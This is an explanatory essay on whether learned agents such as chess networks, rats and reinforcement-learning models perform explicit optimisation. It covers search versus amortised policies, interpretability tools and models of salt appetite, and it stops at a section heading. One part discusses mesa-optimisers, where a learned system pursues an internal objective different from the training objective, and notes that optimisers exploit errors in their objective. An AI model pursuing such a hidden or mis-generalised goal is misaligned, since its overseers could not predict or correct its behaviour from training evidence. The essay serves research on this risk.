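# Do learned agents perform explicit optimisation against a fixed objective?

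## What explicit optimisation means and how to test for it

An agent that has learned to do something well may choose each action by predicting where its options lead and taking the one that scores best by some internal standard, or it may simply respond as past training has shaped it to, without weighing options. This question arises for animals, people and the artificial neural networks behind modern AI, and the answer affects what the agent will do in a situation it has never met.

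A conventional chess program searches a tree of moves. It tries a move, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. A strong human in a one-minute game has little time to search and mostly picks a move on sight. Programs can also play this way. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used Stockfish, a chess program that searches, to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, and trained a neural network to predict the roughly 15 billion results. With no search program attached, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

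Both kinds of player win games, so we can't tell from a record of wins how the winner chose its moves. The same network can even play both ways. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network from scratch. When it played the move it ranked highest, it was rated 1658 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as its opponent. When the network guided a search of 100,000 steps before each move, the rating rose to 3251. The gain comes from correcting the network's initial judgments. For example, a move that wins a pawn may look best until the search finds a dangerous reply. The program then lowers its estimate of that move and spends more of its steps on a safer one.

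Even if a program has no separate search procedure attached to its network, the network's millions of trained connections might carry out a small search themselves, or they might only store learned responses.

### The vocabulary of learning from reward

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. An agent's *policy* maps what it perceives to what it does. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns reward during learning. In chess, it might give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a situation. In the middle of a chess game, the reward is 0 at every move, but the value may change sharply because it is a forecast of how the game will end, and that forecast can be wrong.

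*Model-free* reinforcement learning means learning values or a policy straight from reward: nobody supplies the agent with a model of what its actions lead to, or tells it to build one. The best-known recipe, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in situation s, and nudges it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less, and α sets the size of the update. The term in square brackets is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent expected. Suppose Q is 0.5 for a certain move, the move wins the game (so r = 1 and nothing follows), and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. Over thousands of games, the estimates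 also rise for the earlier moves that set up the winning ones. The agent ends up with good habits without ever having to work out what would follow from a move it has not made.

In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent has a model of the consequences of its actions, either given or learned, and uses it to evaluate actions before acting. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that runs a tree search over a model of its environment and takes the action with the best long-run consequences.

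Both labels describe how people train an agent, but training can have unintended results. A network trained only on reward may have learned to predict consequences internally. The trained agent may also pursue something other than the reward function. Reward adjusts the agent during training, and whether the agent comes to pursue it is a separate question, discussed in the case of the maze agent.

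### Solving each case, or learning the answers

Write U(s, a) for how good action a is in situation s. *Direct optimisation* computes a good choice at the moment of decision by comparing options against this objective:

a(s) = the action a that maximises U(s, a)

The agent does the work again for every new s. *Amortised optimisation* moves the work to an earlier time. It takes many past cases together with good answers to them, and fits the parameters θ of some flexible function f to the whole collection:

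θ = the parameters that minimise the average of L( f(s), a(s) ) over past cases s

L measures how far the output of the function f is from the good answer. From then on, the agent only evaluates f(s) and can act without consulting the objective U.

To amortise a cost is to spread it out. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the word's use in optimisation to variational inference, a family of statistical methods. A statistician who observes x often wants a probability distribution over its hidden causes. She can run a new optimisation for each x to find the best approximation to that distribution, or train one network that outputs an approximation for any x. In Amos's example, which uses images of handwritten digits, the trained network handled a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about eight seconds.

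On Amos's account, many reinforcement-learning policies also count as amortised optimisation, since a policy quickly approximates the answer that a full optimisation over actions would give. Training does not require correct answers to copy, because it can score the function's own outputs and adjust θ to raise the score. This is roughly what happens when a policy learns from reward.

Writers on AI safety compare direct and amortised optimisation because they fail in different ways. Direct optimisation takes time at every decision, improves when given more time, and can find actions that no past case contained. It also exploits any mistake in U as far as the search allows. Amortised optimisation is quick, and it is reliable near the cases it trained on, but further away its reliability depends on how well f generalises. It seldom fully matches the performance of what it imitates. In a tournament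 among programs, the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2299, while Stockfish, at the same time setting used to generate the network's training answers, scored 2711.

Strong systems usually mix the two. Braun's program, like the AlphaZero system it follows, decides which move to explore next by maximising

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is now the value the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the network gives the move at first glance, N(s) and N(s, a) count visits to the position and to the move, and c is a constant. At the start P dominates, so that trained instinct settles where the search goes first; as visits mount up, the search's own findings take over. Braun then trains the network to predict how the search spread its visits. Each round of search turns into the instinct that guides the following one.

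### Optimisers that training produces

Stockfish clearly optimises directly, since people programmed it to search. It is harder to tell whether a network has learned to search without being programmed to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". It calls a learned system that fits this definition a *mesa-optimiser*, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta* because the training process is an optimiser that has produced another beneath it. The training process selects according to the *base objective*, while the learned system selects among its own options according to the *mesa-objective*, or more plainly, its internal objective.

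A common example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle well, and a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does not perform any search.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) keeps the term and points out that mesa-optimisers need not come from reinforcement learning. They could arise whenever gradient descent (adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error) trains a flexible enough model, even one that only predicts the next word.

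Hubinger explained on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, why explicit optimisation is defined by what happens inside a network. Two networks may behave identically on every training case although one searches for ways to reach a goal and the other follows rules of thumb. They can then behave differently when the situation changes, and people who had watched only the training behaviour would have had no warning. The same is true of two networks that search but have different goals. Suppose that every door in the training mazes is red and that the reward is for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would collect the same reward until the doors were painted blue.

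The definition still has borderline cases. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues rates each legal move, and ordinary code plays the highest-rated one. This player fits a literal reading of the definition, because it has a set of options, a score and a choice of the maximum. But it does not look ahead through sequences of moves, and its score is a learned estimate. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent goals that worry them. It seems wiser to ask how much explicit optimisation an agent does than to sort agents into optimisers and non-optimisers.

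### Objectives invented after the fact

A looser definition would call a system an optimiser whenever its behaviour maximises some function. Unfortunately that covers everything. Take any program, let π(s) be what it does in situation s, and define

U(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

A program perfectly maximises a utility function U if U is defined to reward whatever the program does. The same is true of a brick or a bottle cap. Writing down such a U requires already knowing what the system does, so U can't be used to predict its behaviour.

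One remedy is to require that the objective be a working part of the agent that an experimenter could alter. If an experimenter reverses the scores in a tree-searching chess program, so that losing counts as winning, the same search will skilfully give its pieces away. A program that maps positions directly to moves has no such part, and would have to be retrained to lose on purpose.

Researchers who prefer a behavioural definition choose a utility function beforehand and test how much of the agent's behaviour it explains. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a thing has goals to the extent that assuming it has them helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies this by building a range of model agents for a given utility function, from hopeless to perfect, each as random as its level of success allows. It then measures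 how well the best-fitting model predicts the real agent's actions, so an incompetent agent can still count as goal-directed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for competence differently, by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use of abilities scores 1. A model that builds a poor tower because it measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it does the best it can with those measurements.

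*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and finds problems both with accounts that look inside the agent and with those that look only at behaviour. That may well be right about a notion as broad as having a goal, but experiments can help answer the narrower question of whether a particular network represents several continuations and picks among them. Behavioural scores do not help much with this question, because a program that searches and a flawless amortised copy of it would receive the same score.

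### Counting optimisation in bits

A common way to state the strength of optimisation has the same limitation. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finding what share of them are at least as good as the outcome the agent got. Then

bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 scores 10 bits of optimisation, and each additional bit halves that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because it is in the top quarter.

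Plain counting treats every outcome as equally likely when no agent is steering. Where that assumption is absurd, one can replace the share of outcomes that are at least as good with the probability of doing at least as well by default, but then one has to specify the default. Readers who commented on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pressed this point. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score may depend more on the surroundings than on the agent. One reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but their scores are very different. The ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. An attempted repair that uses utilities instead of ranks also fails, because adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low.

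The main problem with using bits to test for explicit optimisation is that they measure only results. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, playing the best one is worth 5 bits, whether the player found it by search, instinct or luck. Finding out what search contributes requires comparing the same agent's choices with and without it.

### The four questions

Each of the cases that follow, from salt-starved rats to reasoning models, faces the same four questions:

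1. Does the agent compare options before acting?
2. Does something inside it score them?
3. Does that standard stay fixed?
4. How much does the comparison improve the choice?

A chess program that uses tree search easily meets the criteria for comparison and scoring. Its standard is also fixed, at least within a game, but in a system like Braun's the scoring network changes between rounds of training, so it helps to state the period over which a standard is supposed to stay fixed.

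A made-up objective can also make a changing standard look fixed. An animal values water when it is thirsty but not when it is sated. One can describe this as a standard that changes, or as a single fixed function U(s, a, b) with an added variable b for the state of the body. Adding variables in this way can turn any change in preferences into a fixed function. An investigator therefore has to name the variables in advance, as physiology makes possible for thirst, and treat any remaining variation as a change in the standard itself.

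Chess gives unusually clean measurements on the last question, because engineers can run the same network with and without comparing moves. Ruoss and colleagues did this for AlphaZero and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did it in *Chessformer* for a newer network, which they trained on games Leela played using search. The simplest kind of comparison scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score, without looking further ahead.

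| Network | Reported by | Rating of its top-ranked move | Rating when it scores every legal move | Rating with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Leela-CF | Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | not rated on this scale |
| Braun's network | Braun | 1658 | not tested | 2456 (100 searches), 3251 (100,000 searches) |

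Braun's ratings use a different scale, so only the differences within each row are comparable. One step of comparison adds roughly 90 to 215 points, and a modest tree search adds several hundred more. The gains shrink as search increases. Braun's first 100 searches added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. A better policy can also make up for much of the missing search. Leela-CF, playing its top-ranked move, is within a hundred points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

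### Tools for looking inside a network

The evidence for animals and people comes mostly from their behaviour in carefully designed experiments. Researchers studying neural networks can also examine their internal workings. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called its activations. Four tools for working on activations recur in the later cases.

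A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as the square on which a piece will stand three moves later. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the probe may also compute the answer itself, in a way unrelated to the model's own computation. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the game board. They counted only the activation probe's improvement over that baseline as evidence about the network.

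*Ablation* removes a component, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and checks what the network can no longer do.

*Activation patching* needs two inputs, one clean and one corrupted, that differ in one controlled respect. In the version that *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes, researchers run the network on the corrupted input but replace one layer's activations with those from the clean input. If this restores the clean behaviour, that layer carries information the behaviour depends on.

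*Steering* adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the activations while the network runs, to push its behaviour one way. Researchers commonly get the direction from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions.

Interventions such as ablation, patching and steering can show that a representation affects what a network does, which a probe cannot. In a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that earlier probes had drawn partly on activations that were only correlated with the network's plan, and that interventions based on those probes worked less well than interventions on the activations that carried the plan. However, a strong intervention may simply break the network. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) excluded every case in which steering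 produced gibberish, because damage is not evidence of a plan.

Researchers also have to find the right part of the activations to change. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers first train a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large set of more readable features. This process loses a good deal of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million such features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. A search for a plan among the features can therefore miss one that is present in the original activations but absent from the reconstruction.

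The best studies combine these tools. Nainani and colleagues say that a language model plans for a later word if a feature for that word is active early on, and if suppressing the feature removes the word and also changes the words leading up to it. If the model were improvising, suppressing the feature would leave the lead-up unchanged and affect only the end. Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, closer to direct optimisation. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They test for the plans with probes and for the influence with interventions. Their evidence for evaluation comes from observing plans form and change inside the network. Interpreting that evidence depends more on judgement, yet evaluation is the condition that determines whether the agent scores plans internally.

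## Rats short of salt: pursuing a basic drive without planning

A chess program judges positions by the same standard throughout a game, but an animal's preferences can reverse within a day. A hungry rat works for food that it ignores after a meal. A rat normally finds strong salt water disgusting, yet drinks it eagerly when its body runs short of sodium. An animal could cope with such changes by planning, which means predicting what each option leads to and judging the result by what its body needs now. Some reinforcement learning methods achieve the same flexibility with less computation, and an experiment with salt is a good test of them.

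### The lever that predicted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, the rat got a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. When a different lever came out of the opposite wall, the rat got a 17% sugar solution. A third lever predicted nothing. Touching a lever did not change what the rat received, so this was *Pavlovian* learning, in which an animal learns what a signal predicts, rather than *instrumental* learning, in which it learns which of its actions bring rewards.

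Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then injected them with the hormone deoxycorticosterone and with furosemide, which makes the body excrete sodium. Together these drugs mimic the signals the brain receives during a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced.

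The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out, and within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable or more interested in levers in general.

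Until then, the rats had only ever found the strong salt solution disgusting. The experimenters didn't squirt it into their mouths again until later that day, when the rats licked their lips and paws as they would for sugar, about 40 times as often as they had for salt on any previous day. Five days later, the rats had recovered their sodium and had not tasted the 9% solution again, but the salt lever no longer attracted them and once more partly repelled them.

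The experiment used only twelve rats, but nearly all of them changed in the same way, and the result agrees with earlier experiments. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) lists studies going back to the 1960s in which rats newly short of sodium returned to places or drank flavours that they had already learned to associate with salt.

### Why a single learned value fails

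The usual model of how animals learn from reward is *temporal-difference learning*, a relative of Q-learning that values situations instead of actions. It uses the same discount γ and step size α, and estimates the value of each situation x:

V(x) = E[ r(x) + γ r(x′) + γ² r(x″) + … ]

E stands for the average over whatever may happen, and x′ and x″ are the situations that come next. Everything after the first term equals γ times the value of the next situation. The agent can therefore check its estimate one step later, without waiting to see how things end:

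δ = r(x) + γ V(x′) − V(x)

V(x) ← V(x) + α δ

The prediction error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected. Many neuroscientists identify it with brief changes in the firing of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger.

Suppose the salt squirt gives a reward of −1, γ is 1, α is 0.1 and all the value estimates start at 0. On the first trial, the squirt's value falls to −0.1, but the lever's value stays at 0 because the squirt was still valued at 0 when the lever came out. On the second trial, the lever leads to a squirt valued at −0.1, so the lever's value falls to −0.01. After many trials both values approach −1, and the lever itself has become repulsive.

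The agent has stored only the number −1, which would be the same if the lever predicted a mild shock. When sodium runs short, nothing marks this −1 as out of date, and the agent has to taste salt again before a prediction error can correct it. A general rise in motivation doesn't help. Multiplying −1 by a larger positive number makes the lever more repulsive, and adding a bonus to every lever would have drawn the rats to the useless one too.

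An obvious repair is to make the value depend on the state of the body as well as the surroundings. The agent then learns one value for the lever when sodium is normal and another when it is low. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Bases* that this would take far more experience, since need varies continuously and the agent must learn separate estimates for each level. A worse problem for the salt experiment is that the rats had never experienced low sodium before. Anything they carried over from normal days would have led them to avoid the lever.

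### One value for each kind of reward

The solution that Millidge and colleagues propose is to keep the kinds of reward apart while learning, and combine them only when the agent has to act. They assume that the total reward is a weighted sum:

r(x) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x)

Here rᵢ(x) is the amount of reward of kind i, such as the quantity of salt or sugar received, and the weight wᵢ reflects how much the body currently wants it. The agent learns a separate value for each kind by ordinary temporal-difference learning:

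δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γ Vᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

Vᵢ(x) is then a forecast of how much salt, say, will follow from x, whether or not salt is welcome. To get the overall value, substitute the weighted sum into the definition of V. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the weights can move outside:

V(x) = E[ Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x) + γ Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x′) + … ] = Σ wᵢ E[ rᵢ(x) + γ rᵢ(x′) + … ] = Σ wᵢ Vᵢ(x)

If the weights never change, this gives exactly the same answer as learning a single value. The agent can also compute the new value immediately when the weights change, by using the new weights in the sum. The model is called *reward bases* after the basis vectors of linear algebra, a small set of which can generate many other vectors by weighted addition.

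Suppose each lever predicts one unit of its own liquid. Salt normally has a weight of −1 and sugar a weight of 1. A sodium shortage raises the weight of salt to 2.

| Lever | Salt expected | Sugar expected | Value on a normal day | Value when short of sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The salt lever's value overtakes the sugar lever's without any new tasting. By contrast, an agent that stores only one value per lever starts from −1 and has to learn from salt squirts that are now worth 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate after n tastings is 2 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ, which rises above zero at the fourth tasting and passes the sugar lever's value at the eleventh. If the agent were free to avoid salt, it might never taste it often enough to learn that the salt lever is now better.

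Millidge and colleagues simulated the experiment and found the same contrast. Their reward-bases agent turned towards the salt lever immediately, while the agent with a single value kept avoiding it. The researchers assumed that approach was proportional to value and scaled the results to fit the rats' behaviour, so the simulation explains the direction of the change better than its size.

Each Vᵢ is an average over what the agent did while it was learning, which limits the model in a way that the salt levers are too simple to reveal. Suppose a left-hand passage always leads to one unit of salt, and a right-hand passage leads to a fork with five units of salt on one side and water on the other. An agent that learned the layout while it disliked salt always took the water, so it forecasts no salt from the right-hand passage. When it runs short of sodium, it goes left and misses the larger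 supply, whereas a planner with a map of the passages would take the right-hand passage. If the forecasts are accurate and the agent has one for each action, choosing by the reweighted values is never worse than continuing the old behaviour, but it can be much worse than the best choice.

The agent also needs a separate forecast for salt before the shortage begins. Evolution could plausibly have supplied one for something as vital as sodium, but not for every object that might one day become useful. Learning may also depend on need. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish that first met a food signal while hungry later chose it much more often than fish that met it while full. They explain such results with a version of the model in which the strength of a reward's weight sets how fast the agent learns about it. In that version, an agent completely indifferent to salt would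 learn nothing about where to find it. The rats avoid this problem because they strongly disliked the salt during training, so its weight was negative rather than zero.

### Where the weights come from

So far the change in weight from −1 to 2 is an assumption. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* derives such changes from the body's need to keep quantities like temperature, glucose and sodium close to their ideal levels. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body as a point H with one coordinate hᵢ for each regulated quantity, and the ideal, or *set point*, as H\*. The *drive* is a measure of the distance between them:

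D(H) = ( Σ | hᵢ\* − hᵢ |ⁿ )^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome that changes the body by K is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

For a single quantity with a set point of 10, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An animal at level 4 has a drive of 36. A meal that adds 2 lowers the drive to 16, so its reward is 20. At level 8 the same meal has a reward of 4, and at level 10 its reward is −4 because it pushes the body past the set point.

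Defined in this way, seeking reward and keeping the body stable turn out to be the same task, as long as the agent discounts the future. Write Dₜ for the drive at time t. The discounted sum of all rewards rearranges to

Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γ D₂ + γ² D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent maximises its reward by minimising the discounted sum of later drives. Without discounting, the terms on the left would cancel in pairs, leaving only the first and last drives. An animal could then nearly starve without reducing its total reward, provided it ate well in the end.

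This theory explains why the same meal is worth different amounts on different days, but it does not by itself explain the rats' response to the salt lever. The drive changes the reward the animal gets from swallowing, so the animal still has to swallow before it can learn. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted agents of this kind to rats choosing among salt solutions. Their agents keep one value per action and revise it after each drink. This works for rats that are free to drink, but it cannot account for a change that comes before the first taste.

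The two models can be combined, however. Keramati and Gutkin show that the reward for a small change K is approximately K multiplied by the rate at which the drive falls as sodium rises. That rate can therefore serve as the weight of salt in the reward-bases sum. In the example above, where the drive is (10 − h)², the weight is 2 × (10 − h), which is 12 at level 4, zero at the set point and −4 at level 12. An animal born with this rule, and able to sense its own sodium level, would value salt correctly the first time it ran short.

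The animal's standard is also cruder than the formula suggests. Because a mouthful takes time to reach the blood, Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate K from taste. They cite a study in which thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth, but not for water delivered directly into the stomach, although both relieve thirst. Rats short of sodium likewise pursue a taste that has usually come with sodium. If they have never had lithium chloride, they take it as readily as table salt, because the two taste alike to them. The agents of Duriez and colleagues do the same.

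### Storing where the future leads

Two other methods also let an agent change goals without relearning. The *successor representation* stores, for every pair of situations, how often the agent can expect to visit one after starting from the other, with later visits discounted. If M(x, y) is the expected number of visits to y from x, then

V(x) = Σ M(x, y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all situations y. When rewards change, the agent keeps M and puts in the new r. The reward-bases forecast is a compressed form of this, since Vᵢ(x) = Σ M(x, y) rᵢ(y): it records how much salt lies ahead without recording where.

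Millidge and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated room of 36 squares containing three objects, only one of which was valuable at any time. When the valuable object changed, the reward-bases agent and the successor agent recovered about equally well, and both did better than an agent with a single value. The reward-bases agent stored 108 numbers and the successor agent 1,296. The extra memory lets the successor agent handle any new set of rewards, including ones nobody anticipated. It does not remove the puzzle in the salt experiment, though, because the agent still needs the salt squirt's new value of 2, and the rats had not tasted the squirt in that state. The successor agent also shares the weakness of making forecasts that reflect its old behaviour.

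*Linear reinforcement learning*, which Emanuel Todorov and colleagues developed between 2007 and 2012, overcomes that weakness for a restricted class of problems. The agent has a default way of behaving, such as wandering at random, and pays a cost that grows as it departs from the default. Imagine a maze with a salt exit and a sugar exit, where the only reward comes on leaving. For each place x, the agent learns the chances P_salt(x) and P_sugar(x) that default wandering from there would end at each exit. It then computes

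z(x) = e^(r_salt) P_salt(x) + e^(r_sugar) P_sugar(x)

where r_salt and r_sugar are the current rewards at the exits. The best policy takes the default probability of each possible step, multiplies it by z at the place the step leads to, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a fork with an exit on either side and a coin toss as the default, rewards of −1 for salt and 1 for sugar send the agent to salt 12% of the time. If the reward for salt rises to 2, the figure becomes 73%.

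These probabilities are optimal for the new rewards, and the agent gets them by changing two multipliers. The method combines the probabilities of different courses of action rather than averaging the actions themselves, so a driver who would like to turn either left or right does not steer down the middle. It relies on assumptions that few real tasks meet exactly. The most important are that the agent can set the probability of each next step directly and that the penalty for departing from the default has a particular mathematical form.

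### Evidence from dopamine neurons and insects

If the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, different dopamine neurons should carry different prediction errors. Millidge and colleagues tested this on existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons, made while one monkey looked at pictures that predicted various amounts of juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the kind of reward as well as its value to the monkey. When they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, no shuffle produced as many as seven such neurons. One neuron fired below its resting rate after the picture for a large portion of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward.

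Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, so the simplest form of the model, with a separate group of neurons for each reward, looks wrong. A simulated network could still learn the right values from mixed signals, however. Nineteen neurons from one animal offer only preliminary support, and they test only half of the model. The monkey wanted both foods throughout, so the recordings cannot show whether the brain reweights its forecasts when needs change.

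A study of rats bears more directly on that. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let eight rats eat their fill of either food pellets or sugar solution, then measured their dopamine during trials in which a signal showed which of the two was coming. On the first trial, dopamine after the signal was lower than usual for both rewards, with no significant difference between them. A difference appeared a few seconds later, when the lever came out but before the rat had received either reward. Millidge and colleagues fit their model to this later measurement. The model fits the earlier measurement less well, and Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that rats need some experience in the new state to update their learned signals fully.

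It is also unclear how much of the switch in salt appetite dopamine causes. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found that a salty taste lowered the activity of dopamine neurons below baseline in normal rats but raised it well above baseline in rats short of sodium. Yet the depleted rats drank just as much salt after the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine and is central to many theories of reward. Verharen and colleagues infer that the change begins elsewhere and that the dopamine neurons only reflect it. They measured drinking, not how strongly a learned signal attracted the rats, so dopamine may still play a part in the lever experiment, but their result weakens the case that it is the whole mechanism.

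Planning in mammals is usually thought to depend on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Insects have no cortex, but dopamine neurons help fruit flies adjust what they seek to what their bodies need. Flies learn what smells predict in a part of the brain called the mushroom body, and Millidge and colleagues describe an arrangement there that is very close to the simple form of their model. One set of cells encodes what the fly senses. The output cells and dopamine neurons sit in separate compartments, and particular dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship or harm. This shows that evolution can build the necessary wiring in a very small brain, but not that rats use the same wiring or that a fly would pass the rats' test, which involved a need the animals had never felt and an outcome they had only ever disliked.

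### Did the rats foresee the salt?

Robinson and Berridge concluded instead from their own experiment that the change requires model-based information, because the lever must bring back a memory of saltiness for the brain to revalue. Dayan and Berridge argue further that, because the change affected only the salt lever, the rats must have learned what was coming, not merely that it was bad.

Dayan and Berridge also note that ordinary planning does not explain the result. A planner searches a tree of possible events and looks up the value of each outcome. The rats remembered the salt only as nasty, so the tree had no entry for pleasant saltiness. Dayan and Berridge suggest a simpler explanation, which goes back to Pavlov. The signal partly activates the brain's representation of the salty taste, and the body's current state then gives that representation a value, just as it would for real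 salt on the tongue. In support of this idea, more than 80% of the rats made the facial movements that go with a pleasant taste when they saw the lever, before any salt arrived.

How far this differs from reward bases depends on what counts as a model. Dayan and Berridge count predicting an outcome's identity as the most basic form of model-based learning. Millidge and colleagues reserve the term for agents that learn which situation follows which action and use that knowledge to evaluate actions. Their own agent predicts how much salt will come after the lever but not when or how, so it has no model by their definition, though it has a small one by Dayan and Berridge's.

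Other experiments could distinguish the two accounts, because a forecast of the amount of salt or sugar leaves out most features of a real outcome. Dayan and Berridge cite studies in which rats lost interest in a signal after the food it predicted became associated with illness. To explain this, the reward-bases model would need a separate forecast for that food, and eventually for every flavour a rat might taste. Rats therefore seem to store richer predictions than the model allows, at least in some settings, although the salt result can be explained without them.

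Experiments on deliberate action also complicate the planning account. Robinson and Berridge report that rats newly short of sodium often fail to perform an action that earlier earned them salt until they have tasted salt while short of it. This failure would be surprising if the rats could work out that salt would now be good and plan to get it. It makes more sense if need directly changes how strongly cues for salt attract the rats, while deliberate choices rely on remembered experience.

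That is the central idea of *incentive salience*, the theory that Berridge and others have built around this direct pull. It separates "wanting" from both learning and pleasure. A signal attracts the animal when its brain combines what it has learned with the body's present state. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, model this with a factor κ that changes the learned reward r before it contributes to the signal's value. One version uses κr, which can strengthen or weaken an attraction but cannot turn disgust into desire. For the salt case they use r + log κ, so a κ of about 20 raises an r of −1 to 2. The formula describes the reversal, but κ must act only on signals for salt, so the brain must already have marked the lever as one of them. Reward bases can be read as a proposal for how it does that.

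Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, attributes the flexibility to the reward signal. On his account, older parts of the brain contain many small predictors, each of which learns to anticipate one bodily event, such as tasting salt, from activity in the cortex. The brainstem uses these predictions to help set the reward. When a rat short of sodium considers approaching the lever, the salt predictor becomes active and the brainstem rewards the thought. The rat has to learn the predictions, but which events are predicted and how they connect to reward are innate. As in the reward-bases model, a learned prediction of salt is combined with the current need for it. In Byrnes's version, though, the cortex also generates possibilities for the older system to score, which is closer to direct optimisation.

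Millidge accepts that the experiment is compatible with planning but thinks a simpler process is more likely, because approaching a source of salt is such a basic response that the structures beneath the cortex could control it alone. He also argues that animals become hungry, thirsty and tired every day, so if only planning could adjust to these changes, the brain's model-free learning would much of the time drive animals towards things they no longer wanted. Evolution would be unlikely to have kept such a wasteful system. This argument makes a flexible model-free mechanism plausible, but a mammal could have one and also plan, as Millidge and colleagues accept.

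### Is the standard fixed?

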